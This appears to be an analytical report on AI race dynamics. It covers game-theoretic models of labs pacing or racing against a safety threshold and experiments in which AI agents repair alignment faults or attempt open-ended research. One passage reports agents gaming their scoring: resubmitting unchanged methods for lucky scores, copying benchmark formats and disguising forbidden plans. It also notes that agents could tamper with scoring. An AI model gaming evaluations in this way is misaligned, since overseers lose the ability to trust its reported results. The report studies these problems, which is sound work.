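| Baseline | 75% | 47% | 28 points |
| 1.25 times | 66% | 31% | 35 points |
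| 1.5 times | 59% | 20% | 39 points |
| Twice | 44% | 9% | 35 points |

More productive safety research can make the race much less dangerous and still make a realistic agreement more valuable, because the labs learn more in each month of the extra year. The gap in risk between racing and the agreement widens at first, but it must eventually close, since the whole racing risk is only 9 percent at four times the yield.

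### Labor and time as substitutes

All these results depend on how the model measures safety knowledge, which is the yield multiplied by the number of months. Eighteen months at the baseline yield produce 1.55 units of knowledge, and so do nine months at twice the yield. Labor and time are therefore interchangeable in the model. A lab with better automated researchers needs less time, and no part of the work has a minimum duration.

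That assumption favors automation. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the half of learning that needs no dedicated chips might include what a lab learns from studying its deployed models. Doubling the yield speeds up this half as well, but AI labor can't make users reveal a model's faults in half the time. If automation doubled only the other half, the overall yield would be 1.5 times as high, and racing risk would fall to 59 percent instead of 44 percent.

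The limit is stricter if the two kinds of work must alternate. Suppose each advance in safety takes a month of research followed by a month of observation. Even free, instantaneous research would then only double the yield, so the racing risk could never fall below 44 percent.

It also matters when automated researchers become good. In Gan's test, the yield is high from the first day of the takeoff period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a yield that starts at the baseline and triples as models improve. At full speed, a lab then ends up with only 37 percent more knowledge, because capability passes through its upper half in about three months, which leaves little time to use the better safety research that depends on the strongest models.

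The same paper tests whether early knowledge still protects much stronger models, using a single regulated lab with no race. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, set to cause a year's delay, reduces the risk by 59 points if the knowledge carries over fully and by 47 points if half of it is lost. Gan's racing model assumes none is lost.

### Where the numbers come from

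The main inputs are judgments, not measurements, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. It supposes, "for the sake of example", that there are three frontier companies and that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover. It also supposes that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could reduce that risk to about 40 percent.

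Gan obtains the safety yield from that last figure by treating the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. The AI Futures Project doesn't describe the case that way, and nobody has measured the yield, so there is nothing to check the result against. Gan also fits κ, the importance of arriving first, so that racing labs choose to devote exactly half of their computing power to capability research. The model therefore starts from an 18-month race with a 75 percent risk, rather than predicting either figure, and works out what would change them.

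Gan repeats the main comparison with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle, and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. The hazard and the racing hurdle are both about a fifth of their former size, so we can rescale the yield test to this case, and labs speed up almost exactly as before. Doubling the yield lowers the racing risk from 25 percent to about 11 percent. It would fall to 8 percent if labs didn't speed up, so they give back slightly less of the gain than before.

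The calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because lateness and the danger that each lab ignores are then enough to push it past the 50 percent share, whatever the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates should be lower than the model's full-speed risk, since they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but they are low enough that this failure matters.

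If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium. The same danger is squeezed into fewer months, which makes each month of exposure worse, so a lab whose rivals choose 50 percent does better by either racing at full speed or almost stopping. Takeoffs this short are plausible, since median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model range from 9 to 18 months. With κ at its baseline value and a 12-month takeoff, labs race at the 95 percent limit and finish in about nine months, with a 79 percent risk.

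The model also works poorly when safety research is weaker than assumed. At three quarters of the baseline yield, no amount of slowing makes a month worth 8.3 percent, so labs race at the limit and the risk reaches 89 percent. At half the baseline, Gan finds no symmetric equilibrium among the speeds tested. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk, and even labs under a common rule would have no reason to slow.

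Safety effort is fixed in Gan's model, so labs can respond to more productive safety work only by going faster, whereas developers in the model by Jensen and colleagues could spend less on safety. The 26 to 34 percent is therefore only the part of the gain that labs lose through speed. Letting Gan's labs choose their safety effort wouldn't show whether they would cut it, because they place no value on serving customers and would simply move the chips used for that into safety. Each lab also picks one research share for the whole race, so it can't slow down when a rival does or speed up to punish one that cheats.

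## Whether faster safety progress makes mutual restraint stable

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole race, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any moment. Restraint can then be stable without a law or a contract, and faster safety research makes it more stable. But safety work that only makes it less dangerous to run ahead can make restraint less stable.

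### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle, given the state of alignment research or of the institutions that have to cope with AI. The threshold rises at a constant speed g. Because g is less than 1, a firm at full speed eventually passes the threshold and then moves further and further above it.

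There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate either stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. After a pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, because the dangerous system still exists.

A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, and development costs nothing. The race has no finish line or final prize.

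Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, two firms that are level go at full speed until they reach the threshold, then advance along it at speed g. If one firm is ahead, it normally holds back while the other goes at full speed until it catches up, so pacing requires the leader to give up its lead.

### The two cutoffs

The result depends on the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard. The actual hazard may rise with distance, but if it is the same at every distance, λ equals it.

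Suppose the firms are level at the threshold. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] to a firm, and racing forever is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]. Racing is therefore worth more when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Firms can't sustain pacing below this cutoff. Either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing forever, because the worst its rival can do is race too. More elaborate threats don't help, since no threat can push a firm below a payoff it can secure alone.

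The second cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If both firms slow down, each loses α(1 − g) of profit growth from its own progress but gets back β(1 − g) because its rival has slowed too. A leader that slows alone gets nothing back, so it keeps racing as long as

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Above this cutoff, a leader at the threshold would rather pace for a while, even though its rival is catching up, so racing in every position is no longer an equilibrium.

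| Effective hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

In an equilibrium here, each firm's speed depends only on the current positions, and neither firm would gain from changing its strategy in any position. The last row rules out only the strategy of racing everywhere. Fudenberg and Koh don't show that every remaining equilibrium is free of racing.

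Between the cutoffs, a firm should slow down only if it expects its rival to reciprocate. In one of the paper's examples, racing is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit to a firm at the threshold with a small lead. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival catches up and keeps racing. By the same formulas, it would be worth 0.370 if the rival caught up and then slowed down too.

AI executives have described their own position similarly. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join. "I think so," he said, in an exchange Fudenberg and Koh quote in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the middle region, the two firms need a shared expectation of restraint more than they need enforcement.

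The leader has to know that the firm behind will race to catch up, and an unconditional promise to pace won't create that expectation. Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply that, between the cutoffs, a firm does best by racing ahead of a rival that will pace no matter what. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a convincing commitment to caution slows competitors down.

Even successful cooperation may not be safe. If the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits, than by pacing. They might prefer this because in the model they consider only their own lost profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

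### An example with a constant hazard

Let α = 2 and β = 1, and suppose the hazard is 0.3 at every distance above the threshold. One unit of time is then long enough for two racing firms to multiply their profits by about 2.7, with a 26 percent chance of disaster along the way. (This example and the calculations based on it below come from the paper's formulas and are not in the paper.)

| Speed of safety, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria when the hazard is 0.3 |
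|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

The hazard is the same in every row, but a pacing firm gives up less speed as g rises. It gives up half its speed at g = 0.5 and a tenth at g = 0.9, which is too little to justify the danger of racing. Pacing becomes possible when g reaches 0.7, and racing everywhere stops being an equilibrium when g passes 0.85.

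At g = 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, so even a binding agreement in their joint interest wouldn't make them pace. They would have only a 5 percent chance of avoiding a disaster for ten units of time. A public exposed to that risk would presumably want a different agreement.

### Faster safety and lower danger

Cheap safety labor could raise g, for instance by finding ways to align more capable models sooner. It could also lower λ by making a model above the threshold less dangerous, perhaps through monitoring that catches more of its misbehavior. People tend to count both as safety progress, but the two have opposite effects on the firms' incentive to hold back.

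Whether better monitoring reduces risk depends on whether the firms are already racing. At g = 0.8, two firms that are pacing face no risk. If better monitoring cuts the hazard above the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15, the hazard falls below the lower cutoff of 0.2 and the firms start racing, with a 53 percent chance of disaster over five units of time. If they had been racing all along, the same monitoring would have reduced their risk over that period from 78 percent to 53 percent.

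The two effects combine in the ratio λ/(1 − g), which is the hazard a firm accepts for each unit of capability it gains by racing instead of pacing. In the example, pacing is possible when the ratio is at least 1, and racing everywhere fails when it is above 2. Halving the hazard halves the ratio. To restore it, g would have to rise from 0.8 to 0.9, which halves safety research's shortfall in speed, 1 − g.

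In Gan's simulation, the labs lost roughly 30 percent of the safety gain by speeding up. Here, two firms that had been holding back could lose all of it by speeding up and end up worse off than before.

AI labor that speeds up capability and safety research equally also weakens restraint. Suppose it doubles both, raising the firms' top speed from 1 to 2 and the threshold's speed from 0.8 to 1.6, while the monthly hazard at a given distance stays the same. The threshold still moves at 80 percent of the top speed, but the difference between the two speeds doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, so a racing firm gains twice as much extra capability in each month of danger. The hazard per unit of extra capability falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. For pacing to be a possible equilibrium again, the threshold would have to move at 1.7 or more.

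### When danger grows with distance

If the hazard is constant, a fast enough threshold always eliminates the racing strategy, because a firm barely above the threshold faces the full hazard of 0.3 and, as g approaches 1, gains almost nothing by exceeding it.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard proportional to the firm's distance D above the threshold, λ(D) = κD. When the threshold moves fast, a racing firm pulls away from it slowly and spends a long time just above it, where the danger is slight. As g rises, the firm gains less from racing but also faces less danger. The ratio of danger to gain approaches a limit, κ/(r − α + β), and may never become large enough to rule out racing.

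The table shows how steep the hazard must be when α = 2 and β = 1, as before, and r = 3, as in the paper's examples.

| Speed of safety, g | Pacing is possible if κ is at least | Racing everywhere fails if κ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If κ is 3, pacing and racing are both equilibria in every row. Even when safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development, then, the firms need some other reason to expect restraint from each other. More patient firms would find restraint easier, because they give more weight to the high hazards late in a race. At r = 1.5, the last row falls to 0.5 and 1.0.

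Nobody knows whether the dangers of AI will mostly appear suddenly or build up gradually. Some may appear suddenly, such as a model's ability to escape its developer's control. Others probably build up, since a model slightly too capable for its developers to supervise may not be much more dangerous than one they can barely supervise.

### Starting too far above the threshold

Pacing can be an equilibrium strategy and still lead to a race, because firms following it will race if they start too far above the threshold. To avoid racing, they would have to pause until safety caught up. Their profits wouldn't grow during the pause, and the danger would continue. If the pause is long enough, the safe growth afterward is worth less than racing now.

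With a constant hazard of 0.3 and r = 3, level firms will accept only a short wait. At g = 0.8, they will pause only if they are less than 0.034 above the threshold. If they raced from the threshold, they would pass that limit after 0.17 units of time, when their profits had grown by about 18 percent. At g = 0.9, the limit is 0.075, which they would reach after 0.75 units, when their profits had slightly more than doubled.

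Faster safety research gives firms longer to turn back, but only if it arrives before they have gone too far. If capabilities are already well ahead of safety, this is a serious problem for the case for automation. Amodei wants to slow down so that risk prevention can catch up, which implies that frontier capabilities have already passed the threshold. A firm with a large lead is also less willing to pause than one with a small lead.

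### Hidden models

AI companies usually have internal systems more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a firm deploys each advance after a fixed lag. Until then, the rival can't see the advance, and the advance produces neither profits nor danger.

A firm can now race in secret, and its rival notices only after a lag. By then the firm has built a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g, which the rival can't close if both then race. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the lag is longer. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing remains stable in the constant-hazard example, with r = 3.

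| Speed of safety, g | Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Any |

Two racing firms double their profits in about 0.69 units of time, so a lag of 0.31 is a little under half the doubling time. Pacing is much less sensitive to secrecy when safety research is faster, and more sensitive when the hazard is lower. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at every lag.

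Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Firms could do this by admitting an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This would shorten or remove the lag, but it wouldn't guarantee restraint. With deployment lags, it is a Nash equilibrium for two equally advanced firms to both race, however short the lag or high the hazard, because neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

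The assumption that a hidden model endangers nobody is optimistic, because companies already use AI agents internally for research, and an unreleased model could cause harm while doing that work.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that can only stop for good. In the model, the danger comes from developing more capable systems, not from having them, so it ends once both firms have stopped. The firms have no threshold to wait for, and safety work can help only by lowering the hazard.

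In one version of this model, the hazard grows exponentially with capability, and both firms stop when it reaches α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. If safety work halves the hazard at every level of capability, the firms continue to a higher capability, where the hazard reaches α. Suppose α is 0.5 and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The firms stop at a capability of 2.3, by which point the total risk of disaster is 53 percent. If safety work halves the starting hazard to 0.1, they stop at 4.0, and the total risk rises to 63 percent. These risks are calculated from the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper.

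A lower hazard also makes delays in learning that a rival has stopped more damaging. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a constant hazard of 1, racing forever is an equilibrium if this delay averages more than 15 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the same formula gives a threshold of 7 units. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would still prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's August 2026 revision lists this delay among the forces that raise the risk of ruin.

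Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can undermine restraint if a firm suspects that the rival never will. The firm can keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and it loses little by doing so when news arrives quickly. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. An agreement to stop together breaks down when the average delay in news falls below 2.3 units of time, and restraint becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

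A lower hazard can have the opposite effect if the danger persists after everyone has stopped. Firms that face a severe background risk have less to lose by continuing, so raising the hazard by the same amount at every level prolongs the race. Safety work that removes a fixed amount of danger at every level would then make them stop sooner. Under the same stopping rule, work that halves the danger at every level would still make them go further.

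### Who moves the threshold?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms' spending doesn't affect the speed of safety progress, g. The model therefore shows what happens after cheap labor has made safety research faster, but not whether racing firms would use the labor for that. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that safety depends on what firms spend.

In the constant-hazard example, if two firms pace from the threshold with r = 3, raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 makes each firm nearly 5 percent more valuable. Each would pay something for faster safety research but would prefer that its rival pay, because the threshold protects both.

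If the firms expect to race, they have no reason to pay for a faster threshold. They will be above the threshold from the start, and a constant hazard is the same however far above it they are, so a faster threshold adds nothing to their profits. Slow safety research could then be both a cause and a result of racing. If the hazard instead grew with distance above the threshold, racing firms would get some benefit from a faster threshold and might pay for part of it.

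Automation also makes g depend on capability. In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed while the firms pause. But if AI agents do most of the safety research, a pause stops those agents from improving, although the existing ones can keep working. The threshold might then rise more slowly than the firms expected when they agreed to pause.

The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Nobody can measure it for AI, and errors in automated safety research could make it look higher than it is. Two firms might then both keep to the apparent threshold while exceeding the real one. In the constant-hazard example, they would face a 26 percent chance of disaster in every unit of time while believing there was none.

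## What automated safety researchers have achieved so far

The race models take the productivity of safety research as given. Supporters of automation expect AI agents to raise it a great deal, and the evidence now supports them for work on model faults that researchers can already measure. Agents can find a way to reduce such a fault within hours, at a small fraction of a human researcher's hourly cost. On research questions that lack such a measure, agents can do the engineering but have not yet produced work that experts accept.

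### Ten faults with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the main experiment with support from Anthropic. They describe it in a blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and in a more guarded paper of August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten alignment failures to reduce:

- sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief)
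- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in a goal)
- concealing uncertainty

The models with these faults were small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, while the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model.

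Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, starting from a literature survey that four other agents had compiled. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results and code. They continued until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

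The score for each failure combined results from three to five benchmarks. Each result was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect result that training closed. For example, training that raises a model from 60 to 70 percent closes a quarter of its gap. The program then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which lowers the score when progress is uneven and makes it zero if any benchmark doesn't improve at all. If a method closes 80, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 43 percent but the geometric mean is 32.

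The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The ban on copying makes the test more relevant to a race, because the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to copy. About three quarters of the methods trained the faulty model partly on its own outputs.

Scores rose on all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, which was sometimes quite different from the others. For prompt injection, it tested a model that was using software tools. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and mostly carried over to Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new situations to provoke bad behavior and a judge scores the result. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

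The repairs were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete set-up closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Claude models also did much of the checking, reviewing the agents' code and serving as both auditor and judge in Petri. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so other groups can repeat the work with different judges.

### Agents against 28 researchers

For a baseline, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented each one and scored it the same way.

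The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted once. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the method works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on general capability, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

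Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Current agents may not need an experienced researcher to give them a direction, at least on problems like these. But all the agents had first read the same human literature, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

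The agents relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods adapted a published technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Agents that had to propose something more novel did much better in the Petri audit on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the experiment mostly shows that agents can adapt known techniques quickly, which is useful but narrower than inventing new ones.

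An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. At $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours of work and $960 for a full 48-hour run. One human idea cost up to $1,200. The agent costs leave out chips. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about 75 hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, plus time for scoring. The agent costs also leave out the work of the people who chose the benchmarks and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate.

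### What the repaired models lost

A repair that is cheap to develop can still make the model perform worse. Every method had to pass a check on three general benchmarks covering academic knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten main runs, and mathematics scores did so in seven, but the model trained against reward hacking lost 10 points in mathematics.

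Instruction following got worse in all ten runs, and the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability stayed the same. Any single drop could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten runs probably isn't, even though some of the runs started from the same model.

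This is the kind of performance tax that Leike thought could be prohibitive on the open market, because a model that follows instructions less well is harder to sell. A developer in a race would care more about this tax than about the savings on staff. A method that cuts the labor cost of safety can therefore still leave the developer who uses it at a large disadvantage in the race.

### A nearly finished commercial model

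Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what an AI company needs. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than Sonnet 5. This version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent.

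If results like this hold up, automation would save time as well as labor. The work took sixty hours, whereas OpenAI needed months for each pass at aligning GPT-3. But the 65 percent figure comes from the same audit the agent was optimizing for, and alignment training presumably has to deal with much more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. They also haven't tested whether the repairs survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a developer would want to do when building a more capable model.

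Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these methods became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying very hard to escape detection, and a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or hide its failures.

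### Open-ended research

Agents did much worse when their task was to answer a research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the structure of language models' "personas" and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

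These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model doesn't explain the contrast with the ten repairs. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for chips. They reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

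The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but tested them on small, handpicked or artificial data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped.

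The automated researchers produced a few minor findings of interest. One was that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. That could be a useful clue for a human alignment researcher, even though the paper reporting it was poor.

The agents did get a rough score from another AI agent, which reviewed their drafts using a conference's review form and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to start again, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims, probably because a rejection gave them little idea which large change would help. Agents repairing a known fault, by contrast, could try a method for half an hour and see whether their score rose.

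This complicates Leike's argument that evaluating research is easier than producing it. The AI reviewers recognized weak papers that the AI researchers couldn't improve, as he would expect. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers can recognize good work or would have rejected any paper, good or bad. The most lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

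Two papers are a very small sample, and their reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the results. The team repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw similar failures. That agent found better data but spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may well do better.

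### What the developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of it had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages, so nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

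OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, agents' total running time was below that of human labor. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

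Labor that is cheap by the hour can still be expensive when people use a lot of it. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agents' work a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. A human researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

Neither the 26 percent nor OpenAI's figures separate safety research from capability research. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by stage, such as designing an experiment or analysing it, but not by purpose. It points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but warns that safety may not keep pace with capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that there is little evidence on whether automation speeds up safety or capability research more.

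In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. By comparison, Gan's illustrative lab gives safety about 9 percent of its research computing.

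Safety appears to get a larger share of the computing Anthropic uses for AI-run research than of its computing overall, which is mildly encouraging. But the figure covers only one week at one company, and it measures computing used rather than knowledge gained. Most of the computing for AI-run research still went to capability work.

Money saved on safety staff could move to capability research as easily as computing power moved to other models when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August. The computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but extra training of other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

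### Which safety work has a score?

An agent can improve a result by trial and error if scoring each attempt is quick and cheap, and the score is closely related to what people want. Some safety tasks meet these conditions much better than others.

| Safety task | Possible source of a score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault | Public benchmarks | Faults that no benchmark covers |
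| Reproducing a published result | The original findings | Whether the findings matter |
| Improving a monitor that looks for sabotage | Simulated attacks | Tactics the simulation leaves out |
| Predicting new faults in the next model | Faults in earlier generations | Faults without precedent |
| Choosing a research question and deciding what would answer it | Expert judgment | Whatever the experts overlook |
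| Deciding whether a safety case is sound | Expert judgment | Errors that the experts don't notice |

Agents have improved fastest near the top of the table. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum within fifteen months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The bottom two rows include the kind of judgment that agents lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

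People can sometimes turn a vague question into one that can be scored. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, has no direct score. But in an earlier experiment that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents worked on a measurable version of the problem. They looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and a program scored the strong model's performance. The experiment can't show whether the same methods would work when nobody knows the right answers.

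Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. They also suggest training a model on the faults of past generations of systems to forecast those of the next. If these ideas work, agents could take over more of the work in the table. Until then, people have to notice a danger and decide how to measure it before agents can work on it.

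### The price of work without a score

Even free agents would leave a large bill for work that experts have to check. Let a be the cost of one attempt by an agent, v the cost of checking it, and q the share of attempts that succeed. Each good result then costs

(a + v)/q.

With an automatic score, the cost of checking an attempt, v, is close to zero, and a low success rate doesn't matter much. In a full run by Chen and colleagues, model use came to about $6 per attempt, so 150 attempts to find one good method cost about $900. For open-ended research, suppose an attempt costs $3,000, an expert needs two days at $150 an hour to review it, and one attempt in ten succeeds (the review time and success rate are invented). Each good result then costs $54,000. Even if the agents were free, it would cost $24,000 for 20 days of an expert's time.

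The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts dominate. By the same logic, if a fifth of the labor cost of safety goes to work that agents can't do, automating the rest can cut the total by at most four fifths.

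Experts also make mistakes, and a large supply of weak research makes their mistakes more serious. Suppose they accept every good result and one in ten bad ones. If one attempt in ten is good, then out of 100 attempts they accept 10 good results and 9 bad ones, so nearly half of what they accept is wrong. Only better agents or better reviewers can reduce that proportion, no matter how many agents are running.

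*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that accepting research with a hidden error is worse than failing to find a way to align the next model. Agents and people who fail at least know it, but a hidden error may lead them to build the model with false confidence. These errors are also likely to be systematic, so a hundred agents that agree with one another may not be much more reliable than one.

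Agents will presumably struggle with open-ended questions in capability research too. But Chen and colleagues expect feedback on capabilities to be easier to get, and worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly. Agents might then raise the productivity of capability research more than that of safety research, which can increase the risk in the model by Jensen and colleagues.

Repairing known faults may be like the first 60 percent of safety in the one-shot race, where making that part free lowered the risk a good deal but further progress on it did not lower the risk any more. Expert judgment would then make up much of the rest. Developers could also mistake rising benchmark scores for progress on all of safety, and that kind of false belief raised the risk in the example based on Jensen and colleagues' model.

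## Which parts of safety work still take calendar time

Automated researchers can find a way to reduce a known fault in about six hours, but a developer can't release a safer model that quickly. It still has to train the model with the fix, test the result, get people to check the tests, and see how the model behaves in use. Some of these steps have to wait for a machine, a person or an event, and adding researchers does little to speed them up. Safety work therefore takes some calendar time however much labor is available. This delay limits how far automation can lower k, the position in the race that a developer gives up for a given level of safety.

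### One safety cycle, step by step

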